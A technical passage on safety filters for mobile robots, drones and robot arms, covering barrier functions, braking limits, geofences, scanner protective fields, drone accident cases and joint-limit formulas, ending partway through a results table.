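Suppose a drone accepts velocity commands and h is its distance from a wall. The condition then limits the approach speed to k times the remaining distance. Suppose also that k = 1.2, the drone is 1 m from the wall, and the controller commands 1.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.8 m/s along it. The closest permitted command is 1.2 m/s towards the wall and 0.8 m/s along it, so the drone gradually turns to fly along the wall instead of stopping abruptly.

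The hard part is finding a valid h. Distance works for a drone that can change its velocity instantly, and other designs use quantities such as stored energy. Wabersich and colleagues describe how to find h systematically, especially within actuator limits, as an open research question.

### When the brakes cannot deliver what the rule demands

Ames and colleagues state the basic quadratic program for a robot with unlimited actuators. On a real robot, whose actuators have limits, a badly chosen k can cause problems.

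If a rule limits approach speed to k times the remaining distance and k is 3, a robot one metre from the wall may travel at 3 m/s. To stay within the limit from that speed, it must decelerate at k times its speed, which is k² times the distance, or 9 m/s². It can brake at only 2 m/s², so it breaks the rule immediately and hits the wall at 2.2 m/s even under full braking. To keep the required deceleration at this distance within 2 m/s², k² can be at most 2, so k can be at most about 1.4.

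That value is safe only at one metre or less. At 4 m the limit on k is 0.7, because the braking the rule requires grows with distance. If the robot has a known top speed, the required braking never exceeds k times that speed, so for a top speed of 1.5 m/s any k up to 2/1.5 = 1.33 is safe at any distance. Alternatively, the designer can replace the straight-line rule with the stopping-distance curve, which has the braking limit built in.

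Engineers call a quadratic program with no solution *infeasible*, but the robot may still be able to avoid a crash. With k = 1.8, a robot 1 m from the wall is allowed to move at 1.8 m/s. The rule then requires 3.2 m/s² of braking, more than the robot can produce, yet the robot can stop in 0.81 m if it brakes hard. Whether it hits the wall therefore depends on what the shield does when the solver finds no solution.

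*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) shows the same failure in simulation. A drone flies at a fixed height among three round obstacles. Its planned route cuts into the required clearance around two of them, so the shield has to steer it away. The drone takes acceleration commands, which affect its distance from an obstacle only after a delay. The shield therefore applies a rate condition twice, first to the distance and then to the resulting speed limit. Close to an obstacle, that limit is roughly 2 m/s per metre of remaining distance, or k = 2 in the rule above.

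With an acceleration limit of 0.75 m/s² or more, the quadratic program always had a solution, and the drone kept the required clearance with about a millimetre to spare. At 0.5 m/s², the program had no solution at 352 sampled instants, and the drone went 1.415 m past the boundary. That boundary included a 0.45 m margin, so the drone ended up nearly a metre inside an obstacle.

A rough calculation is consistent with this threshold. Under the study's settings, a drone flying at a flat wall at 1 m/s, about the top speed of the planned route, would need to brake at a peak of 0.74 m/s². Applying the condition twice makes the drone start slowing earlier. If it kept flying at 1 m/s until it reached the speed limit itself, it would need to brake at 2 m/s².

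The fallback made things worse. Whenever the program had no solution, the simulation executed the task controller's command, clipped to the acceleration limit. The drone then flew almost as deep into the obstacles as the 1.421 m it had reached without a shield, in a run with a higher acceleration limit. The failed run also had the smallest tracking error in the series (0.40 m, against 0.75 to 0.83 m) because the drone went through the obstacles instead of around them, so ranking the settings by tracking error would have favored the one that crashed.

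The study used a simplified model with perfect knowledge of the obstacles, so its numbers don't transfer to a real drone. The mechanism does.

A shield can watch for infeasibility before it happens. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test for robots with a single control input. The barrier sets the least braking that is safe, the actuator sets the most that is possible, and the gap between the two is the control authority that remains. A robot 1 m from a wall at 1.2 m/s, with k = 1.2, must use 1.44 of its 2 m/s², which leaves 0.56. If the gap turns negative, no permitted action exists. (With several barriers, each can be feasible alone while no single action satisfies them all.)

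The solver can also fail for purely numerical reasons. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that, with general-purpose solvers, such a failure is hard to distinguish from a safety condition that no available action can satisfy. The paper proposes a method that determines in a finite number of steps which of the two has occurred. The distinction matters because a robot with no safe action left needs its fallback at once, while a numerical failure calls for a better solver.

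### Checking that a fallback still works

Predictive and backup methods start from a fallback that the robot can definitely carry out. In the simplest version, which Hsu and colleagues call model predictive shielding, the shield simulates one cycle of the proposed action followed by the fallback. It accepts the action if the simulated robot avoids the failure set and reaches a state where it can remain safe, such as standing still on clear floor. If the check fails, the shield executes the fallback, which it verified in the previous cycle.

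At 1.5 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s², the ground robot needs 0.56 m to stop, ignoring reaction time. It has 0.75 m of clear floor and makes ten decisions a second, so it travels 0.15 m per cycle at that speed. The shield lets it hold its speed for one cycle, which leaves 0.60 m. A second cycle at that speed would leave only 0.45 m, so the shield brakes after the first, and the robot stops with about 4 cm to spare.

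This method needs no grid or barrier function, and it works as well for a model with twelve variables as for one with two. However, the shield blocks any action from which its fallback cannot recover. If the fallback is to brake in a straight line, the robot must keep its full stopping distance from a pillar, even when it could easily swerve around the pillar.

A *predictive safety filter* computes a new rescue plan at each cycle instead of relying on a fixed one. The plan is a sequence of N actions that respects every limit, ends in a small set of states known to be safe, and starts with an action as close as possible to the one the controller proposed. The robot executes only the first action before the filter plans again. If the model is exact, a solution always exists at the next cycle, because the filter can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one action that keeps the robot in the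 safe set.

Wabersich and colleagues show that a longer plan enlarges the set of states the filter accepts, until it approaches the full viable set. This takes several orders of magnitude more onboard computation than the other shields they tested. A gust that the model omits can leave the filter with no valid plan. Hsu and colleagues suggest falling back on the last plan that worked. They also describe *tube* methods, which plan for a band of possible paths around the intended one and tighten the limits to match.

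Backup control barrier functions combine a fixed fallback with a quadratic program. Their safe set contains the states from which a backup controller, such as one that brings a drone to a hover, reaches a small backup set within a given time without a collision. The backup controller respects the actuator limits, so as long as the model holds, its action satisfies the program's constraints and the program always has a solution. Singletary (2022), in *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, tested shields with backup controllers on real racing drones to avoid collisions and keep the drones inside a geofence.

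A short prediction time shrinks the safe set, while a long one takes more computation. Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, reduce this computation by storing regions along backup paths that the shield has already verified. A new prediction can stop as soon as it enters one of these regions. In their quadrotor simulations, the drone completed its task safely with a shorter prediction than the standard method needs.

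### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | How much it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | Braking rate, reaction time, a fixed obstacle ahead | The robot can stop before contact | Little, unless the robot could have swerved |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | A model, bounds on the disturbance, about six variables at most | Safety under every disturbance within the bounds, apart from grid error | The least possible |
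| Control barrier function | A valid h that respects actuator limits | The robot stays where h ≥ 0 while the program has a solution | Often a lot, depending on h |
| Predictive or backup filter | A safe end state, a fallback or planner, fast computing on board | A working fallback at every step, if the model is accurate | Less with a longer prediction or a better fallback |

The pendulum example gives figures for the last column. Wabersich and colleagues had a controller push the pendulum at full torque, first one way and then the other, for six seconds, and all the shields kept it within its limits. By a linear approximation, about half of the permitted combinations of angle and speed are viable, and reachability recovers nearly all of them. With the parameters used, the barrier function's safe set covers only about 19% of the permitted combinations, but the barrier function removed the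 rapid switching that reachability caused near the boundary.

A predictive filter that planned 20 steps (one second) ahead accepted slightly more states than reachability did with its cautious threshold. It also changed the controller's commands less than any other practical shield did. When it planned only two steps ahead, it changed them the most.

For a wheeled base that brakes in a straight line, the stopping formula is usually enough, and anyone can check it by hand. For a machine with up to about four variables, designers can compute the full reachability map. For drones and legged robots, a backup filter is often more realistic, as long as the fallback works from every state where the shield relies on it. Designers can also combine methods. Hsu and colleagues point out that the reachability value V is itself a valid barrier function wherever it is smooth, so a designer who can compute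 it gets both the largest safe set and gentle corrections.

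## Collision boundaries and flight volumes for mobile robots and drones

Every method for computing where a shield must intervene starts from a clearance, such as one metre of free floor ahead. Computing that clearance requires a shape for the robot, a shape for everything around it, and sensors that place those shapes correctly. If any of these is wrong, the shield will brake too late or keep the robot out of gaps it could use, even if the stopping formula is perfect.

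### Shapes for the robot and its surroundings

A circle is the simplest shape for a robot because it stays the same whichever way the robot faces. Suppose the warehouse robot's base is 1.2 m long and 0.8 m wide. The smallest circle around it has a radius of 0.72 m, and about 41% of that circle is empty floor. A shield using this circle would keep the robot out of a 1.3 m wide aisle, although the base would fit with 25 cm to spare on each side. The circle is exact only when the robot turns on the spot, because the corners of the base then sweep out that area.

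A rectangle wastes no space, but the shield has to track the robot's heading, and each distance takes longer to compute. Many designers compromise with a row of smaller circles. Three circles of 0.45 m radius cover the same base and stick out only 5 cm at the sides, but they stick out 25 cm at the front and back, compared with 12 cm for the single circle.

The shield also needs a model of the robot's surroundings. An *occupancy grid* divides space into cells and marks each one free, occupied or unknown. A *distance field* stores the distance from each cell to the nearest obstacle, so the shield can look up a clearance in one step, but the robot must recompute the field when something moves. Both lose any detail smaller than a cell. A *point cloud* stores the individual points measured by a laser scanner or depth camera, with no information about the space between them.

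*Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (Harms, Jacquet and Alexis, 2025) combines a grid with spheres. The drone maps its surroundings in 20 cm cells, and the shield keeps the drone's centre at least 0.5 m from the centre of each of the 400 nearest occupied cells. The drone is 0.52 m wide, but the narrowest doorway it can use is 0.8 to 1.2 m wide, depending on where the cell boundaries fall. The 0.5 m radius is also slightly too small in the worst case. If we treat the drone as a box, its corners are 0.40 m from its centre, and a cell's corners are 0.17 m from its centre, so covering every orientation would take a radius of 0.57 m.

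Rather than check 400 constraints separately, the shield merges their scores into one with a "soft minimum":

h = −(1/κ) · ln Σ e^(−κ·hᵢ)

The merged score h is never higher than the lowest individual score, so the merged rule is at least as strict as the separate ones. With κ = 20, one obstacle with a score of 1 gives h = 1, and 400 obstacles with that score give h = 0.70, so clutter tightens the envelope a little. On a laptop processor, the calculation took about half a millisecond for 1,000 obstacles.

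Harms and colleagues tested the shield in a cluttered hallway with a controller that only flew straight ahead at 1 m/s. The shield steered the drone around some obstacles and over another, and left it hovering at a dead end. In a forest, an operator deliberately tried to crash the drone into the trees and the ground, but it kept its 0.5 m distance throughout. The merged score still often dropped below zero, which the team attributes to disturbances such as the light wind. The method ignores most actuator limits, so these flights are weak evidence of how it would perform at higher speeds.

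Some camera-based maps use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as blurred ellipsoids. These have no definite edge, so the designer has to choose where each one ends. In *FastBridge*, Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2026) cut the ellipsoids off at one standard deviation because that matched the real scene best. A cut-off that contained 99% of each blur would make each ellipsoid 3.4 times as long in every direction. An assessor should ask for the cut-off, because it changes the envelope more than most of the margins that designers argue about.

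Even a crude collision boundary can help a robot that has no shield. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, ran six published agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of the agents' successful runs included contact with the surroundings, but the usual scores ignore this contact. Pham and colleagues then added a guard that turns the current depth image into a point cloud, blocks any forward step that would leave less than 5 cm of clearance, and remembers where the agent got stuck. In tests where contact stops the agent, the guard removed 62–98% of the collision steps for the five agents that used it. Their success rates rose by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points because they spent less time pressed against furniture.

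The guard uses only the current depth image because old points can linger after an obstacle has left the camera's view. A version that used eight images had a lower success rate. After blocking three steps in a row, the guard starts allowing risky steps so that the agent doesn't get trapped, so Pham and colleagues call it a heuristic and offer no guarantee.

### Table tops, overhanging loads and glass

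Many warehouse robots carry a laser scanner that sweeps one horizontal plane near the floor. A scanner mounted at 20 cm detects a 75 cm high table only as four thin legs with open floor between them. It returns the same readings whether the robot is low enough to drive underneath or has a raised arm that would hit the tabletop. The designer can add a sensor that covers the robot's full height or mark the table on the map as a solid rectangle, though the map will be wrong if somebody moves the table.

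Loads cause the same problem by making the robot larger. If a box extends 20 cm beyond the front of the base, it will hit the shelf while the scanner still measures 20 cm of clearance. The shield therefore needs the size of the load as an input.

Glass is worse because the readings look normal. Most of the laser light passes through a clean glass door, and the scanner measures the distance to the desk behind it. A check for old or missing data will not catch this. Ultrasonic sensors can detect the door, since glass reflects sound, and a designer can also mark known glass on the map.

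Glass or polished metal hit at a shallow angle can deflect the scanner's beam so that nothing comes back. An empty hall beyond the scanner's range also gives no return. The robot may drive into the glass if its shield treats every missing return as free space, but may cross the hall very slowly if the shield treats them as unknown.

### Scanner fields that switch with speed and steering

Driverless industrial trucks, which the safety standard ISO 3691-4 covers, often use a simpler method than continuously computing a clearance. A safety scanner stores several fixed areas of floor, called *protective fields*, and the truck stops when anything enters the active one. The truck needs a longer field when it drives faster.

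The table gives illustrative field lengths for the warehouse robot, assuming a reaction time of 0.2 s and an extra 0.1 m. The robot brakes at 2 m/s² when empty and 1.5 m/s² when loaded. The loaded robot carries a box that overhangs the base by 20 cm, so its field starts at the base and includes the overhang.

| Speed band | Field length, empty | Field length, loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 m/s | 0.18 m | 0.39 m |
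| Up to 0.8 m/s | 0.42 m | 0.67 m |
| Up to 1.5 m/s | 0.96 m | 1.35 m |

Each field must be long enough for the highest speed in its band. An empty robot at 0.9 m/s therefore uses the 0.96 m field, although 0.48 m would be enough. Using more bands wastes less space but means engineers have more fields to test.

A robot that is speeding up must activate the longer field before it exceeds the speed limit for the shorter one. If a shelf already stands inside the longer field, the robot brakes, returns to the shorter field and speeds up again. The shield can prevent this cycle by checking that the longer field is clear before it permits the acceleration. A robot that is slowing down should keep the longer field until its wheel encoders confirm the lower speed.

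Turning changes the shape of the field as well as its length. If the empty robot has to stop while following a curve of 1 m radius at 0.8 m/s, its inside front corner comes to rest 0.62 m to the side of the original centre line. A straight field as wide as the base reaches only 0.40 m to that side, so the corner can strike someone outside the scanner's field. The robot needs 18 fields to cover three directions (left, right and straight ahead), three speed bands and two load conditions. If the steering sensor fails, a field that covers all three directions is the safe choice.

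### When the obstacles move

A shelf stays where it is, but a person can change direction within a step. One approach is to assume the worst motion that is physically plausible. Suppose anyone nearby may walk straight at the robot at speed w = 1.6 m/s. For the robot to be stationary by the time they meet, the distance between them must be at least

p = w·(t + v/a) + v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes, and the other two are the robot's stopping distance. At 1 m/s, with the same reaction time and the empty robot's braking, the total is 1.57 m. If somebody is 1 m away, the robot may travel at no more than 0.59 m/s. It may not move at all if somebody is 0.32 m away, as somebody nearly always is in a corridor at shift change.

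This gets worse as the planner looks further ahead. A person walking at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere in a circle of 8 m² after one second and 72 m² after three. A planner that avoids all of these circles soon has no free floor left, and the robot stands still. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A rule that forbids all contact is stricter still, because even a stationary robot breaks it when a person walks into the robot. The designer therefore has to define failure as contact *while the robot is moving*.

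The alternative is to predict where people will go, for example by assuming they keep their current speed and direction. A robot can then travel at 1 m/s beside a person walking the same way 0.6 m to its side. People share corridors this way, and a robot that cannot do so blocks the aisle. But if the person turns and walks straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s, they meet after 0.375 s, when the robot has only slowed to 0.65 m/s. More data may make such errors rarer but does not bound them, because the person can do something nobody in the data did.

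Rules based on a *collision cone* also rely on prediction. The cone contains every relative velocity that would lead to a collision if nothing changed course. Tscholl and colleagues use it with stationary obstacles, so their shield corrects a drone early when it flies towards an obstacle but doesn't intervene when it flies past. Their flights had 47% less jerk (sudden change in acceleration) than flights using a leading filter for the same kind of map. However, Harms and colleagues point out that an earlier rule of this type, designed for moving obstacles, forbids flying directly towards any obstacle and so can become infeasible in dense clutter. In a closed room every straight line ends at a wall, so a strict version leaves no permitted direction. A time limit helps, and for their backup manoeuvre Tscholl and colleagues check only the stretch that the drone would cover in a short window.

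A robot can combine worst-case assumptions with predictions. The shield needs the worst-case assumption only for as long as the robot takes to stop, which is 0.7 s at 1 m/s. Beyond that, the planner can use predictions, because a wrong one causes a detour or a stop rather than an injury. A robot using this combination still can't move through a dense crowd at normal speed. If the job requires that, the designer needs a machine that can touch people without injuring them, because better prediction alone won't guarantee safety.

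According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, operators who fly drones beyond their own sight must show how the drones will detect and avoid other aircraft. This is easier when the other aircraft broadcast their position by radio, as many crewed aircraft do through a system called ADS-B. To detect aircraft that don't, operators can use cameras, acoustic sensors or ground radar.

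Avoiding one obstacle can cause a collision with another. The Adam Report (2025), a blog that reprints official accident findings, describes a test in which a delivery drone hovered above a cart that staff had placed in the delivery area. When an employee flew a second drone over the delivery drone, it detected the second drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. An evasive action has to pass the same collision checks as any other action, against every obstacle and not only the one that triggered it.

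### Nested flight volumes and geofences

Some of a drone's boundaries are legal limits rather than physical obstacles. Many countries approve complex flights through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which defines two nested volumes of air. The operator plans to keep the drone within the inner volume, the *flight geography*. The *contingency volume* surrounds it. A drone that enters the contingency volume must carry out a contingency procedure, such as holding its position or returning. If it also leaves the contingency volume, it must carry out an emergency procedure, which usually ends the flight.

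SORA also requires a *ground risk buffer*, a strip of land outside these volumes where a drone may come down after an emergency. If a drone's motors stop while it is flying at 12 m/s at a height of 100 m, it falls for 4.5 s and lands 54 m further on, ignoring air resistance. A parachute softens the impact but can carry the drone further. A drone descending by parachute from the same height at 5 m/s in an 8 m/s wind drifts 160 m.

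PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, implements the two inner boundaries as geofences. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes the basic fence as a cylinder around the take-off point, to which operators can add polygons and circles that the drone must stay inside or outside. The autopilot acts only after the drone has crossed the fence, like the robot shield that tests only for contact with the wall, so a drone at full speed will stop well outside it.

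The development version of PX4 adds a contingency geofence at a set distance inside the original one, which becomes the emergency geofence. When the drone crosses the contingency geofence, it holds position by default. Operators can choose a warning, a return or a landing instead, but not flight termination. They can choose termination for the emergency geofence, but PX4 blocks it until they reset a separate safety setting. If the drone crosses both geofences, PX4 takes the more severe of the two actions.

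The distance between the fences has to be at least the drone's stopping distance, v²/(2a). At a top speed of 12 m/s and braking of 3 m/s², that is 24 m. The PX4 guide tells operators to add more for the time the drone takes to build up its braking, and for wind, position error and delay. Some illustrative figures show how much this can come to:

| Contribution | Distance |
|---|---|
| Braking at 3 m/s² | 24.0 m |
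| Building up and releasing the braking at 4 m/s³ | 4.5 m |
| Delay of 0.3 s | 3.6 m |
| Position error | 3.0 m |
| Total | 35.1 m |

If a tailwind reduces braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the total rises to about 39 m. With an outer fence of 100 m radius, that margin leaves 37% of the area for normal flight. Halving the top speed to 6 m/s cuts the braking distance to 6 m, so a slower drone may have far more usable space on a small site.

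The margin is fixed, so it is a cruder safeguard than shields that compute a stopping distance from the drone's current speed. PX4 will stop a drone drifting towards the fence at 1 m/s in the same place as one approaching at 12 m/s. However, anyone can check the rule with a tape measure and a map.

PX4 does not check whether the settings make sense, so if the margin is wider than the space inside the fence, the drone is in breach everywhere. When an operator sends the drone to a new position, PX4 checks the destination but not the path to it. PX4 also has no contingency fence for altitude, so the operator has to leave vertical room by planning lower flights. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so they need a margin at least as wide as the radius of the circle they fly while waiting.

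A severe emergency action such as flight termination can work as intended. AAIU's *Final Report* (2026), from Ireland's air accident investigators, covers a delivery drone that hit a building near Dublin in 2023 while descending to a customer's address. The impact triggered flight termination, which released a parachute, and the drone came down in a clear area beside the building. The accident substantially damaged the drone, but the investigators received no reports of injuries.

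### A crane and two cables

A geofence can keep a drone away from a building site only if somebody has added the site to the geofence data. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. An independent website has reproduced the factual narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation, in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) for the first drone and NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) for the second.

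| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Amazon's crews scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so the latest information, which showed a clear route, was almost three hours old. The drones were due to fly at about 200 feet (61 m). The crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet at the time and that the drones struck it at 150 to 165 feet, although the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet. Whichever figure is right, there was almost no vertical margin, and the crane could have extended to 300 feet.

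The NTSB narratives give no cause and don't establish whether the drones' own sensors detected the crane. The weather was clear and calm, with ten miles of visibility. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the MK30 has an onboard perception system for finding a clear landing spot and cruises at up to 73 mph (33 m/s). At that speed, the first drone would have been about 1.4 s from the crane when its data stopped 46 m away. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) suggested that either the autonomous systems had failed or the planning had a gap. Both may be true, since a drone that relies on a scan from the ground most needs its own sensors when that scan is out of date.

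The second collision was easier to prevent than the first. The second drone left the delivery centre more than seven minutes after the first drone's data had stopped, and hit the same crane. When an aircraft stops sending data, its last position is evidence of a hazard, and a simple rule could close the airspace around that position until someone has checked it. According to FLYING, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association also saw the repeat collision as a sign of a systemic problem.

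Amazon paused its flights near Phoenix and planned to resume them two days after the crashes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reported that the company denied the drones were at fault and added visual inspections for cranes. More inspections shorten the time a new crane can go unnoticed, but even an hourly check would leave up to an hour of flights exposed. A stronger rule would treat each inspection like any other sensor reading and mark the route unsafe once the latest inspection passes a stated age.

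Cables pose the opposite problem, because they may hang in the same place for years but are hard to detect. In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it lifted off after a delivery, but made a controlled landing. On 20 November 2026, another Amazon drone hit a fibre-optic cable in a Detroit suburb while climbing away. It lost a propeller and came down on the roof of a garage or shed, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that federal regulators have opened an investigation. A witness in *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) describes noticing that the drone was underneath a wire and about to rise into it.

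A laser scanner with a beam every half a degree leaves gaps of 9 cm between beams at a distance of 10 m, so a cable 1 cm thick can fall between them. A finer grid or a better distance field won't reveal a cable that no beam hit. Surveyors can record cables before the first delivery to an address, and the operator can then forbid flight around and beneath them. The drone can also climb back up the column of air it has just descended through, which it has already found clear, provided the wind has not pushed it sideways.

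## Limits on joints, speed, torque and self-collision

A robot arm's own joints are easier to measure than cranes or cables. Each joint's limits are fixed, and its encoder measures its angle to a small fraction of a degree. Deciding how fast a joint may approach a limit is harder, because that depends on how hard the joint can brake, which varies with the load, the arm's posture and the voltage of the power supply. An arm can also hit itself while every joint is well within its range.

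### Four layers of limits

The same joint usually has several limits, one inside another.

| Layer | What it protects | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's limits | The task, by leaving room to correct the path | The planner slows the arm or picks another path |
| Controller's software limits | Gearboxes, motors and cables | The controller aborts the motion |
| Safety-rated limits | People and equipment nearby | The robot slows, then stops |
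| Mechanical stops | The arm's structure, if everything else fails | The joint hits a solid block |

Safety-rated limits may be implemented in software too, but the manufacturer has to show how reliable they are. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires performance level d, on a scale from a to e, for most industrial robots. Level b is enough for arms of up to 10 kg that move at no more than 250 mm/s and exert no more than 50 N. The new edition also adds safety functions that cap a robot's stopping time and distance.

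Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* describes a safety-rated position limit for each joint. The arm slows down or stops before it reaches the limit, so the designer doesn't have to add a stopping distance. Not every arm does this, so an assessor should check which kind of limit the data sheet specifies.

Each layer of limits should take effect before the next one out. If the planner's limits are looser than the controller's, the controller has to enforce the limit, which it does by aborting the motion. Fraunhofer's *Joint velocity violation when at joint limits*, a software issue report, describes this on a remotely operated arm. The program scaled its commands to fixed limits, but the arm's maximum joint speed falls towards the end of a joint's range, so the controller could abort the motion with a velocity error. An abort protects the gearbox but interrupts the task, and on a legged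 robot it may cause a fall.

The planner's limits can't replace the others either. *Torque Control with Joints Position and Velocity Limits Avoidance* (2023) points out that a joint can exceed its limits even when the planned path stays within them. The controller may still overshoot when the robot is pushed or starts away from the path.

### Clamping the position

Blocking only the commands that would take a joint past its limit in the next control cycle can let the joint keep its speed, or even speed up, when it is close to the limit. Suppose a joint is 0.01 rad (0.6°) from its limit, moving towards it at 2 rad/s, and the controller runs 1,000 times a second. The joint will travel only 0.002 rad in the next cycle, so the command to continue is allowed.

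Five cycles later, the joint is at its limit and still moving at 2 rad/s. Keeping the next position within the limit, as the rule requires, would now take 4,000 rad/s² of braking. Even at the start, stopping within 0.01 rad would have taken 2²/(2 × 0.01) = 200 rad/s². A joint that can brake at 10 rad/s² needed 0.2 rad to stop, so the rule took effect far too late.

Zanolli and Del Prete (2023), in *Robust Satisfaction of Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration Control*, describe a conflict between bounds in which the position limit requires more braking than the acceleration limit permits, so no command satisfies both.

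A common improvement is to reduce the permitted speed in proportion to the angle left before the limit. *Joint Safety Limits Explained*, a guide for the PR2 research robot, describes this method with "soft" limits placed inside the hardware limits. As with the straight-line rule for the robot and the wall, the designer must match the slope to the brakes. With 10 rad/s² of braking and a top speed of 2 rad/s, the steepest safe slope is 5 rad/s per radian. At top speed, the joint then starts slowing 0.4 rad from the soft limit, twice as far out as necessary.

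### The viable joint speed

The stopping formula for a robot facing a wall also works for a joint, with angles in place of distances: braking at a constant rate a from speed v, the joint turns through v²/(2a). If x is the angle left before the limit, the joint can stop in time only if v²/(2a) ≤ x, which gives

v ≤ √(2·a·x)

The elbow row in the warehouse robot's table is the same rule in degrees, with 3° added. For a joint that brakes at 10 rad/s², the rule gives these speeds:

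| Angle left | Highest viable speed | Speed it may hold for another 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 rad (11.5°) | 2.00 rad/s | 1.90 rad/s |
| 0.05 rad (2.9°) | 1.00 rad/s | 0.90 rad/s |
| 0.01 rad (0.6°) | 0.45 rad/s | 0.36 rad/s |

The values in the last column account for the control period because the check uses the state at the end of the cycle, as in the wall example. Close to the limit, even a 10 ms period reduces the permitted speed by a fifth.

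Testing only the end of each cycle can still miss a violation within the cycle. For example, suppose a slow controller with a period of 0.1 s is moving a joint at 0.63 rad/s toward a limit 0.02 rad away. If it commands 9 rad/s² of braking instead of the full 10, the joint ends the cycle 0.002 rad short of the limit and moving away from it. The joint passes the test, even though it went 0.002 rad past the limit during the cycle. Zanolli and Del Prete therefore compute the permitted accelerations from the whole path between two samples, using a short list of formulas that a controller can evaluate at every cycle.

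Their method also allows for disturbances, such as modelling errors, sensor noise and delays. If these can reduce the joint's acceleration by up to w, the bound becomes √(2·(a − w)·x). When w is a third of a, every viable speed falls by 18%. They tested this in simulation on a Baxter robot arm by commanding one joint to move 0.5 rad past its limit while a disturbance of that size acted on every joint. The new method stayed within both the speed and the position limits. Clamping broke both, as did the method in Del Prete's earlier *Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration/Torque Control of Robot Manipulators*, which ignores disturbances, although it overshot the position limit by less than clamping did.

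The drawback was a stronger oscillation in acceleration near the limit. A joint that stops partway through a control cycle keeps applying the same braking until the cycle ends, so it moves backward. The controller then sends it forward again. Using a longer period in the formulas than the controller's actual period reduces this oscillation.

Commercial arms use the bound too. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives the maximum speed of each joint of its FR3 arm as √(2·a·x) minus a fixed offset, up to a cap. The offset reduces the first joint's permitted speed to zero at 0.036 rad before its position limit.

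The limits Franka Robotics publishes for different layers are inconsistent. For the fifth joint, the speed formula assumes braking at 17 rad/s², but the same page limits commanded acceleration to 10 rad/s² on every joint. The formula allows that joint to move at 3 rad/s when it is 0.38 rad from its limit, but stopping from that speed at 10 rad/s² requires 0.45 rad of travel. A planner that obeys the formula can therefore reach a state from which no permitted command stops the joint in time. Franka Robotics also suggests simpler, narrower ranges for planners. At the edges of those ranges, the suggested top speeds exceed the formula's limits by 1% to 4%, so a planner should slow down before reaching the edge.

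### What a joint can really deliver

The bound is exact if a is right, but a is rarely constant. Suppose an elbow motor can exert 30 N m, and the forearm and its load act like 4 kg at 0.5 m from the joint. When the forearm is horizontal, gravity pulls it down with a torque of 19.6 N m. The motor can brake an upward swing at about 50 rad/s² because gravity helps, but it can brake a downward swing at only about 10 rad/s².

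Adding one kilogram to the gripper cuts the deceleration available when the arm is moving down to 4.4 rad/s². Stopping from 2 rad/s then takes 0.46 rad instead of 0.19. Folding the arm so that the original 4 kg sits 0.25 m from the joint raises the available deceleration to 81 rad/s². Gravity is probably also why Franka Robotics assumes a deceleration of 6 rad/s² for the first joint, which turns about a vertical axis, but only 2.6 rad/s² for the second, which lifts the whole arm.

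Torque limits protect the gearbox by restricting the force available for braking. They often also restrict how quickly torque may change. A program that commands the FR3's torques directly may change them by at most 1,000 N m per second. A joint with a limit of 87 N m therefore needs 0.17 s to go from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other, and for the first half of that time it is still accelerating. If software reduces a torque command after the shield has approved it, the shield's check no longer applies.

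Supply voltage also affects how hard a joint can brake. A strong braking current in a fast-spinning motor takes up a large share of that voltage, so a fast joint brakes weakly at first and harder as it slows. Assuming constant deceleration therefore overestimates braking at high speed, when the joint needs the most room to stop.

*VRA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this effect. Every millisecond, the method calculates which currents the voltage allows, now and a few steps ahead, and converts them into a range of accelerations. The joint-limit formulas then use that range instead of a constant. Because the motor model is never perfect, a final check reduces any command the motor still could not carry out.

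The team first sent sudden torque commands of 20 or 30 N m to two different motors, at 24 V and 25 °C and then at 36 V and 45 °C. Commands based on the older rules frequently asked for more voltage than was available, and the new method greatly reduced this. Next, they drove one motor at high speed towards its position and speed limits. They compared their method with Del Prete's earlier one, which they ran with a generous and a cautious constant acceleration limit. These are the averages over three trials when the formulas looked 10 ms ahead:

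| Acceleration limit | Peak speed deviation | Torque deviation | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
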